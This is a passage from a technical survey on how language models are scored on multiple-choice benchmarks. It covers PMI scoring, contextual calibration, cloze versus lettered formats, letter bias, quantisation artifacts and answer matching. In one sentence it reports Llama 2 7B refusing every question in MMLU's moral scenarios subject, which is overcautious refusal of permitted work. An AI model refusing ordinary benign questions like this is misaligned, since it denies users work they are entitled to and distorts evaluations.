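| COPA (causes and effects) | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | about 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

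The column "Without the question" shows the accuracy of always choosing the candidate that is most likely after the domain prompt alone. On OpenBookQA, this method does much worse than random choice, so the right answers tend to be unusual phrases, and PMI scoring gains almost 25 points over the raw score. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the method does better than random choice, and PMI scoring loses accuracy because it removes that clue.

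Holtzman and colleagues' explanations are consistent with this. They found many stock phrases among the right answers in ARC-Easy. HellaSwag's wrong endings came from GPT-2 and often sound strange on their own, so a model can reject them with little use of the passage. COPA fits less well, because PMI scoring helps there even though the more likely phrase is right slightly more often than chance.

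To test whether competition caused the low raw scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. In the original version, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gives the first a higher probability, although the second is correct. In the reversed version, each reason comes first and the model always scores the same text, "the bar closed", so different wordings can't compete.

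This stabilised the scores in the example. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-likelihood from about −16 to about −20 in the original version, but it stayed at about −12 in the reversed version.

The effect on accuracy was less clear. If competition were the main problem, reversing the questions should have made raw scoring more accurate. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and didn't change for one. For the largest model, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which might have hidden a gain. They conclude that competition is the primary cause of the lower scores, but the figures support this only weakly. PMI scoring also corrects for how common a phrase is in general, which could help even if the right answer had no synonyms.

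Wiegreffe and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers had earlier tried a similar rule on GPT-3, with "Answer:" or "A:" as the general text, and that it improved results on only 5 of 17 datasets.

### Contextual calibration

In a classification task the candidates are the same for every question, for example "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 often favoured one label whatever the review. They identified three causes:

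- GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that was most common among the solved examples.
- It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive examples followed by a negative one, a version with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.
- It preferred words that are common in its training text. When sorting texts into 14 topics of equal size, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

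Contextual calibration corrects for this bias by measuring it with an input that contains no information. The evaluator keeps the instructions and solved examples but replaces the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%. With one prompt that had a negative example followed by a positive one, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

The general formula turns the vector of label probabilities **p** into corrected scores **s**:

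$$\mathbf{s} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{W} = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{0}$$

Here **p**cf holds the label probabilities for the content-free input, and softmax converts scores into probabilities without changing their order. With these settings, the rule amounts to dividing each label's probability by its probability when the input is "N/A" and choosing the largest result. Suppose a review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". The corrected values are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the label changes to "Negative". A review now needs a "Positive" probability above 61.8% to be labeled positive.

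Contextual calibration is almost the same calculation as PMI scoring, but the two mainly differ in the text used for comparison. Zhao and colleagues keep the solved examples, so their correction accounts for the biases those examples cause. Holtzman and colleagues use only the short domain prompt, which mainly corrects for common words. PMI scoring works more naturally when every question has its own options. Without solved examples, it beat the published results for contextual calibration on all five classification datasets with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and on four with the largest GPT-3. The prompts may explain part of this difference.

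Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to LAMA. They replaced the subject of each query to make a comparison text, such as "N/A was born in", and used it to calibrate the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Without solved examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 23.5% to 30.1%. With four examples, accuracy was 62.0% before calibration and 61.8% after. Gains were often larger on classification tasks. For example, accuracy at sorting news articles by topic rose from 43.9% to 73.9% without examples.

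Accuracy after calibration depends on the content-free input. On film reviews with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration. Calibrating with a single input gave between 69.1%, with "the", and 79.4%, with "the man.". Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty text, which gave 79.0%.

An input that seems neutral can also favour one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example from a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Dividing by the resulting probabilities would penalise a correct "yes".

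### How much can competition matter?

An improvement under PMI scoring doesn't show how much surface form competition there was. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore looked for a way to measure it directly. For each candidate *a*, let *G*ₐ be the set of all texts with the same meaning, including *a* itself. The amount of competition is the probability that goes to the other wordings:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{a} \left[ P(G_a \mid q) - P(a \mid q) \right]$$

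Nobody can list every synonym, so an evaluator can't compute this sum. But the total probability of the listed candidates is easy to compute:

$$\text{PMA} = \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)$$

PMA stands for probability mass on answer choices. The probabilities of all wordings of all candidates sum to at most 1, so competition is at most 1 − PMA.

This leads to a simple test. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. That leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to other words for a puddle, the puddle's total would be only 0.45, and the whirlpool bath would still win. In general, competition can't have changed the choice if

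$$1 - \text{PMA} < P(a_1 \mid q) - P(a_2 \mid q)$$

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two highest-scoring candidates. In the invented example with the cup, the three probabilities add up to only about 0.06, and the top two differ by 0.003. The other 0.94 could easily change the result. Failing the test doesn't mean that competition did change the choice, because most of that probability might belong to texts that mean something else.

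Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried to move probability onto the candidates by listing them in the prompt and adding solved examples. They tested six models on OpenbookQA, CommonsenseQA and part of MMLU. On MMLU with one solved example, the test ruled out competition for 0.9% of the answers from OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, when the prompt left out the options. Listing the options as plain text raised this to 38%, and listing them with letters raised it to 78%. Competition could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices on any of the three benchmarks when the prompt included the options and two solved examples.

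But accuracy didn't always rise. OPT 30B and curie, a smaller GPT-3 base model, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, even though the options had the least probability then. Across the prompts for MMLU, the rank correlation between accuracy and PMA was −0.84 for both models. It was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which are both instruction-tuned. The largest GPT-3 base model was about equally accurate with all three kinds of prompt.

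An experiment that removed parts of the prompt helps explain this. On MMLU, listing the options without the question raised their total probability from almost zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more percentage points but increased accuracy by 12. A model can identify the acceptable answers from the list, but it needs the information in the question to choose between them. A prompt can therefore raise the probability of every option without making the right one more likely to rank first.

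Listing the options can also make a base model less accurate, because a question followed directly by its answer is closer to the text continuation it was trained on. Listing them therefore helps only if reducing competition improves accuracy more than the less familiar format lowers it.

PMI scoring improved accuracy in all of these tests when the prompt left out the options, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models when the options were listed. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend showing base models only the question and correcting the scores, and showing instruction-tuned models lettered options without a correction. Their evidence comes from models available by early 2023. They had no directly comparable pair of models with and without instruction tuning, so it's difficult to separate the effect of that training from other differences, such as overall ability.

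### Four rules on fifteen models

Gu and colleagues compared the rules on newer base models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used the same five solved examples for every question in a benchmark and left the options out of the prompt. For PMI scoring, the general text was "Answer:". The table gives the average accuracy of the 15 models and the rule that OLMES prescribes:

| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | Per character | PMI | Prescribed |
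|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6% | 65.3% | 67.6% | 68.4% | PMI |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% | PMI |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 70.0% | Characters |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% | Characters |
| MMLU | 39.5% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% | Characters |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% | Characters |
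| Social IQA (social situations) | 51.5% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 53.0% | Characters |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 70.5% | Raw |

The right answers in the three benchmarks scored with PMI tend to use unexpected words, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub". OpenBookQA benefited most from PMI, which was the best scoring rule there for all 15 models.

For five other benchmarks, Gu and colleagues chose to divide by the number of characters because this gave the best or nearly the best results and the Evaluation Harness already offered it. It also takes less compute than PMI scoring, which needs a second run through the model for each candidate to get its score without the question. On MMLU, PMI was the best rule for slightly more models, but the averages were equal and the extra compute seemed unjustified.

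BoolQ uses the raw score, even though normalizing by character count did slightly better on average. "Yes" and "no" are each a single token, so there is no length to correct for. The higher score arises only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". Gu and colleagues also rejected PMI here, arguing that a model should be able to produce such common words without help.

In a tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, the model must choose which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. The evaluator puts each word in the blank and scores the text after it. Because that text is the same both times, all the rules pick the same word, and OLMES uses the raw score.

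These prescriptions lose little accuracy compared with choosing the best rule for each model separately. The average loss was 1.1 points on BoolQ and no more than 0.6 on the others. Gu and colleagues chose the rules partly by their accuracy on the same questions, but an evaluator who adopts them for a new model can't adjust them in that model's favour.

The best scoring rule may change as models improve. On ARC-Challenge, PMI scoring was best for most of the weaker models, while division by characters matched or beat it for the four strongest by this measure. CommonsenseQA shows a similar shift, with Llama 3 8B scoring 4.3 points lower under the prescribed PMI rule than under division by characters.

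Such differences can reverse the ranking of two models. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 7B by 74.2% to 70.3% with division by character count, but Falcon 7B wins by 73.4% to 69.9% with PMI scoring.

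## Showing the options: cloze, lettered and hybrid formats

Raw, normalised and PMI scores all work with a prompt that contains only the question. An evaluator can also list the options in the prompt, which can change the result more than the choice of scoring rule does. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge both ways, and it answered 69.0% correctly without the options and 93.7% with the options listed by letter.

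### One question in three formats

The table sets out the question about planets in each format, with slashes for line breaks.

| Format | Prompt | Texts the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: Which planet has the shortest day? / Answer: | "Mercury", "Jupiter", "Earth", "Venus" |
| Lettered | Question: Which planet has the shortest day? / A. Mercury / B. Jupiter / C. Earth / D. Venus / Answer: | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
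| Hybrid | Question: Which planet has the shortest day? / Mercury / Jupiter / Earth / Venus / Answer: | "Mercury", "Jupiter", "Earth", "Venus" |

In the cloze format, the model can't compare the options, and the right answer also has to be likely text to score well. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) describes a question that asks which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*. A line of Shakespeare is unusual English, so it may get a low score even from a model that knows the play. Some questions don't work in this format at all. Gu and colleagues mention the option "none of the above", whose truth depends on options the model can't see.

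In the lettered format every answer is a single token, so its length no longer matters and its wording matters much less. The model runs only once, whereas cloze scoring takes one run per option, or two with PMI. But the model has to both identify Jupiter and produce the letter beside it in the list, an ability that Robinson and colleagues call symbol binding. Most tokenisers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list to make it the same token as the letter they score.

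The hybrid format, which Wiegreffe and colleagues used, lists the options as plain text so that the model can compare them without using letters. The evaluator scores whole answers, so length and wording affect the scores again. Whenever a prompt shows the options, with or without letters, the model may also pick up clues from them without using the question.

### Linking letters to answers

A model can know an answer and still fail to give its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) includes questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with four lettered colours to choose from. The model doesn't need to recall anything to answer, so if it gets the question wrong, it has trouble with the format.

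Robinson and colleagues found such trouble in GPT-3. With the options in the order pizza, lollipop, French beans, it chose A, which meant pizza. When they reversed the order it chose A again, which now meant French beans. To measure this, they put each question to a model in every possible order, *n*! of them for *n* options, and recorded which answer it chose each time. If *N*(*a*) is the number of orders in which the model chose answer *a*, the agreement for that question is

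$$\text{PPA} = \frac{\max_a N(a)}{n!}$$

PPA stands for proportion of plurality agreement. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. A model that always chooses the letter A picks each answer in six of those orders, so its PPA is 25%. A model that picks the same answer whatever the order scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong.

On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT model scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model scored about twice as high as GPT-3. OpenAI had made both by training GPT-3 further, on code for Codex and on instructions for InstructGPT. The smaller InstructGPT model's low score suggests that this training isn't enough if the model is too small.

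The models that could use letters also scored higher with them. With five solved examples, GPT-3 scored 57.4% on OpenBookQA under the best cloze rule and only 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% with cloze and 83.0% with letters. Robinson and colleagues then tested Codex on 20 benchmarks, with as many solved examples as would fit in the prompt. Letters raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on average, even though the researchers used whichever cloze scoring rule did best on the test questions.

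They also randomly changed the case of letters in the answers, as in "wHirLpOol". This lowered cloze accuracy by an average of 12.4 points across three benchmarks, but lettered accuracy by only 1.3 points. The odd capitalisation made the answers less likely as text without making them much harder to recognise in a list.

Base models can acquire symbol binding during pretraining. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Its lettered accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze accuracy was already above chance. A chance-level score on a lettered test is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks the facts.

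### Preferences for letters and positions

Models that can use letters may still favour some of them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found such preferences across 20 models. In samples of 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 right answers under each letter, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. When the researchers moved every right answer in MMLU to A, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41.2%. An instruction-tuned Falcon model with 40 billion parameters had the opposite preference, scoring 38.3% with every right answer at A and 69.1% with every right answer at D.

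In an ordinary list B is always the second option, so a preference for B looks the same as a preference for second place. Zheng and colleagues separated the two in GPT-3.5. For each letter, they calculated the model's accuracy on questions where that letter was the right answer, and they used the standard deviation of the four accuracies as a measure of bias. On MMLU it was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could appear at any position. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0, so most of this model's bias came from the letters. But LLaMA 30B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on MMLU and ARC when the letters were removed.

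Removing the letters from the prompt gives the hybrid format. This lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU by only half a point. For the open-weight models, however, Zheng and colleagues scored the full option texts by their length-normalised likelihood, and accuracy usually fell. They advise against using the format to remove bias.

The alternative is to keep the letters and rotate the options. The evaluator moves each option up one place, with the top one going to the bottom, until every option has stood beside every letter once. Each option's score is the average probability of its letter:

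$$\tilde{P}(o_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(\ell_{k,i} \mid q, k)$$

Here ℓₖ,ᵢ is the letter beside option *i* in rotation *k*. An invented example with three planets shows the effect:

| Rotation | A | B | C | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mercury 0.54 | Jupiter 0.37 | Earth 0.09 | Mercury |
| 2 | Jupiter 0.76 | Earth 0.13 | Mercury 0.11 | Jupiter |
| 3 | Earth 0.44 | Mercury 0.28 | Jupiter 0.28 | Earth |
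| Average for the letter | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 | |

The model chooses A every time, so a test with one order would mark it right only if Jupiter were option A. Averaged over the rotations, Jupiter scores highest at 0.47, followed by Mercury at 0.31 and Earth at 0.22. The bottom row measures the bias. A model unaffected by letters or positions would average 0.33 for each letter.

With four options, rotation takes four times as many runs, and using every order would take 24 times as many. Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, which needs fewer runs because it rotates the options for only a small share of the questions, such as 5%. For each of these questions, it takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities across the rotations and rescales the means to add up to 1. In the example, this gives 0.60 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for C. PriDe averages these estimates across the rotated questions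 and divides the letter probabilities on all other questions by the averages. Dividing the first rotation's probabilities by the example's estimates gives 0.90 for Mercury, 1.48 for Jupiter and 0.60 for Earth, so Jupiter wins without the other two rotations. Contextual calibration uses the same division but estimates the bias from an input such as "N/A".

Changing the prompt worked less well. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order didn't reduce its bias on MMLU, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias only from 5.5 to 4.5 points. Solved examples can even reverse a preference, as with LLaMA 30B, which tended to avoid C without examples and to favour it with five. Gu and colleagues therefore chose examples whose answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters.

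### When the first token isn't the answer

Evaluators usually compare the probabilities of the letters at the first position after the prompt. This suits a base model, which is likely to continue "Answer:" with an answer, but an instruction-tuned model may start its reply in some other way. If it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.03 and "C" 0.02, comparing the letters records the answer A, even if the model then writes "Sure! The answer is C." The comparison uses only the small probability of replies that start with a letter, which the model would rarely give.

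Wang, Ma and colleagues (*My Answer is C*, 2024) identified conversational openings and refusals as two causes of such mismatches. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Look at the Text*, 2024) compared the two ways of reading an answer on MMLU. They asked the models to give only a letter, and trained a classifier to find the chosen option in each written reply.

| Model | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text | Questions on which the two disagree |
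|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and Llama 2 began with a space. Reading the letter probabilities one or two tokens later made the results somewhat more stable, but the written answers still changed less when the researchers reordered the options. For Gemma and the smaller Llama 2 model, the written answers also had less letter bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

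Reading a model's written answer can also lower its score. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed the whole subject when scored on its text. First-token scoring ignores refusals and always records a choice. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, so evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

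These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Mismatches were already rarer in larger models in 2024, at 13.2% for Llama 2 70B, and many current models write a reasoning trace first, so their first token isn't an answer. Evaluators of such models generally take the answer from the written response. The 2026 version of *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties, keeps cloze scoring for base models. Instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write up to 2,048 tokens, and a program extracts the answer.

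Hua and colleagues' results for Gemma-2 suggest that probability scores can also mislead with models newer than those in the table. Those results don't isolate the first token, so they give no mismatch rate. Before using letter probabilities with a new model, an evaluator can measure the rate by having the model write replies to a sample of the questions and counting how often they name a letter other than the most probable one.

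### Which format suits which benchmark

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the cloze and lettered formats on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 24 billion parameters. They used no solved examples, and divided cloze scores by the number of tokens. The table gives the average accuracy of all the models:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Lettered | Change with letters, in points |
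|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5% | 77.8% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7% | 69.4% | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9% | 73.5% | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.6% | 89.1% | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 40.1% | 63.6% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 65.6% | 58.1% | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 78.0% | 60.3% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8% | 34.4% | −36.4 |

Lettered options helped on benchmarks made up mainly of questions, many of which begin with a phrase like "Which of the following". The cloze format did better where the right option continues or completes a text. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining consists of predicting how texts continue.

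Part of the difference comes from testing without examples. The cloze prompts for the question benchmarks contained only the question, without the word "Answer:" after it. One solved example raised Llama 3.1 8B's cloze accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 45.9% to 65.9%, but its lettered accuracy only from 70.8% to 73.1%. On HellaSwag, two examples raised the same model's lettered accuracy from 25.2%, which is chance, to 56.5%, still well below its cloze accuracy of 77.6%. The largest instruction-tuned Mistral model was one exception to the averages. It did better with letters on all eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where it scored 86.3% with letters and 80.7% with cloze.

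Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the better format for each question. If the model answered a training question correctly in only one format, they labelled the question with that format, provided the model also gave the right answer a higher probability in it. If the model was right in both, they chose the format with the clearly larger gap between the top two options. They left out questions that the model got wrong in both.

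This selection raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, compared with the better single format for each benchmark. On the other benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points on MMLU to a gain of 0.7 on CommonsenseQA. A classifier trained on labels people assigned by grammatical rules did much worse, losing 17.0 points on OpenBookQA.

The large gains may not show that the models knew more than a single format revealed. According to the paper's description, the classifier receives the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If this is the position of the right answer, the classifier can use it to exploit a model's letter bias. Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.1% on PIQA with letters, about what a model would get by always choosing the same one of the two. Suppose it always chose A. The classifier could send every question with the right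 answer at A to the lettered format, where the model would always be right, and the rest to the cloze format, where it was right 76.7% of the time. If the answers were evenly split, accuracy would be

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 76.7\% \approx 88.3\%$$

The reported figure is 88.4%. For HellaSwag, which has four options, the same calculation gives 72.0%, close to the reported 71.8%. This agreement doesn't prove that the classifier worked this way, but an evaluator should repeat the experiment without the answer's position before relying on the gains. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two fixed formats, which doesn't involve the classifier.

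### Quantised models under both formats

The choice of format can also change the measured effect of altering a model. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it needs less memory, and developers check what it costs by testing the model before and after. In November 2026, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, wrote the measured change as

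$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{instrument}}$$

The last term is the change in the test's own error. It matters if, for example, quantisation makes a model more likely to choose the first option. The researchers tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than two billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and scored the same questions in both formats.

Some of these models answered lettered questions almost entirely by position. In HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one, with the correct one listed first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order, 0.5% with the order reversed, and 47.6% in the cloze format. Storing the parameters at 4 bits significantly changed how often the models chose the first option in all eight cases, increasing it in five and decreasing it in three.

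The measured effect of quantisation could therefore depend on the scoring. For the larger SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, going from 16 to 4 bits changed accuracy as follows:

| Scoring | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cloze, per token | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, raw score | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 points |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured by cloze and lettered scoring had a correlation of only 0.10. When Abbas and colleagues split the questions in half at random, the two halves had a correlation of 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring, so random noise limits the correlation between the formats only to about √(0.70 × 0.84) = 0.77. Position preference doesn't explain the whole disagreement either, because averaging the lettered scores over all rotations raised the correlation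 with cloze scoring only to 0.13.

Ten changes in accuracy were significant under per-token cloze scoring. Only one of them, a 3.9-point loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Easy at 4 bits, was also significant in the same direction with both raw and PMI scoring. None of the six changes on HaluEval at 4 bits met this standard, and three of them reversed under one of the lettered orders. On the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, there were no significant changes in 48 tests with cloze scoring, but ten in 32 with lettered scoring. The right answer also came first in TruthfulQA's original order, so shifts in position preference could account for most of those ten.

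The study doesn't show whether larger models have the same problem. For small models, Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring under more than one rule, and treating an effect as established only when the rules agree on its direction and significance. They also advise saving every option's raw score, because the chosen answers alone can't be rescored later.

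## Taking the options away and grading free answers

Averaging over the positions of the options reduces position bias in a multiple-choice test, but the wording of the options can still reveal the right answer. An evaluator can avoid both problems by showing the model only the question and letting it write a free answer. The rule for grading that answer can change the score as much as the question format does.

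### Finding the right option without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how well a model could pick the right answer from the options alone. For each benchmark, they trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to do this without seeing the question, then tested it the same way on other items from that benchmark.

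| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Designers had already tried to remove such clues from two of these benchmarks. In the original TruthfulQA, a model could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out of four. Version 2 has only one wrong option, but the trained model still reached 83%. Untrained models that see only the options do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself, but the trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag.

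MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. More options make random guessing less successful, but the trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, perhaps because the generated options have a recognisable style.

Some of these correct choices are still lucky guesses. If the model can identify the right option for a share *s* of the questions and picks at random among *n* options for the rest, its accuracy is

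$$A = s + \frac{1-s}{n}$$

This gives a share of 34% for MMLU-Pro and 19% for MMLU.

The experiment shows that the options contain clues, but not that a model taking the test uses them. Qwen3-4B learned the clues by training on items with the right answers marked. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that sees the question may get some of the same items right without the clues, so an evaluator can't simply subtract the 34 points from its score. And where the options are full statements, a model can sometimes use real knowledge to pick out the only true one.

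### Four ways to grade a free answer

Exact match accepts a reply only if its text equals the reference answer, usually ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Paris Métro station whose owner has the reference name "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)", so the correct reply "RATP Group" fails. Accepting similar text doesn't help here, because the wrong answer "Paris" is closer in spelling to the reference than "RATP Group" is.

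A list of aliases lets the program accept several names, such as "PSG" and "Paris SG" for the football club Paris Saint-Germain. This works for names with a few known variants, but nobody can list every wording of a longer answer. Hand-written rules can allow for more of the valid variations. In an earlier study of legal questions by some of the same researchers, such rules raised Mistral 7B's score from 7.8% with exact match to 60.1%.

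A judge model can instead read the question and the reply and grade the reply as correct or incorrect. Without a reference answer, grading may be as hard as answering the question, because the judge has to recall or work out the answer itself.

In answer matching, the second model, or matcher, also receives the reference answer. It only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. If the reference is "Jupiter", the matcher should accept "the largest planet in the Solar System" even though the two answers share no words.

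Matching answers to a reference suits questions with one right answer. If a task asks for any network that contains a loop, there are many correct answers, and most differ from the reference. Chandak and colleagues point out that checking for the loop directly is much easier than checking whether two networks have the same structure.

### Agreement with the correct verdict

To compare these methods, Chandak and colleagues measured how often each gave the correct verdict on individual questions. They used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

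$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two sets of verdicts agree, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from random verdicts with the same proportions of right and wrong. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

They first used the hardest problems in MATH, whose answers a program can check. They had Qwen2.5-7B write answers to the problems and took the program's grades as the truth.

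| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze format | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option rated true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge, no reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, graded free answers less accurately without the reference answer than a model about 400 times smaller that checked them against it. In 85% of the cases that multiple choice graded wrongly, the tested model got the question right with the options and wrong without them.

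The tests in the top three rows give the model a different task, so their low values don't reflect careless grading. The judge and the matchers, by contrast, mark the same written answer as the program does. The cloze format also gives the model no chance to write out its working, which hard mathematics usually requires.

This disagreement can occur even when the averages are similar. When Qwen2.5-7B rated each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods gave the same verdict on only about 72% of the questions, as calculated from these averages and a π of 0.43.

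### Human grading and changed rankings

Many answers in MMLU-Pro and in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, are in ordinary language, so no program can check them reliably. Two of the researchers therefore graded about 800 written replies from four models for each benchmark. They used web search and calculators and spent more than a minute per reply on average. For the comparison, they kept 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond that both considered answerable without options and that had a single right answer.

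When recent DeepSeek and Llama models checked free answers against a reference answer, they agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged answers without a reference agreed less with the humans, and multiple-choice scoring agreed even less. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

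The comparison somewhat favours matching, because the humans also graded each reply against the reference. If the reference is wrong, the humans and the matcher will tend to make the same mistake, and a judge that correctly accepts a different answer would count as wrong.

Removing the options also changed which models ranked highest. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers had optimised the models that moved up for chat. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best scored only 60%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the result shows that evaluators can't assume models will rank in the same order with and without options.

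Multiple-choice benchmarks usually need filtering before they can be used this way, because some questions make no sense without the options ("Which of the following is correct?") and others have several acceptable answers. An automatic filter kept about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions, and the human graders rejected more of the sample they saw. The remaining questions come disproportionately from subjects with numerical answers, so the filtered benchmark measures a different mix of knowledge from the original.

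Cost is a smaller obstacle, since answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models. Models wrote longer replies when they were given options, often because they worked out an answer first and then started again if it wasn't on the list. Model rankings stayed much the same with three different matchers, but Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from a matcher by giving vague replies or several answers at once.

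### Limiting the model to one name per answer

An evaluator can also deal with different wordings by controlling what the model writes. El Hamdani and colleagues did this with Retrieval-Constrained Decoding, which works on models whose token probabilities the evaluator can access:

1. For a question about a relation, such as what a structure is made of, collect every answer that a database lists for that relation.

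2. Give each answer a single name, its Wikipedia title, and store the names in a tree that shows which tokens can follow which.

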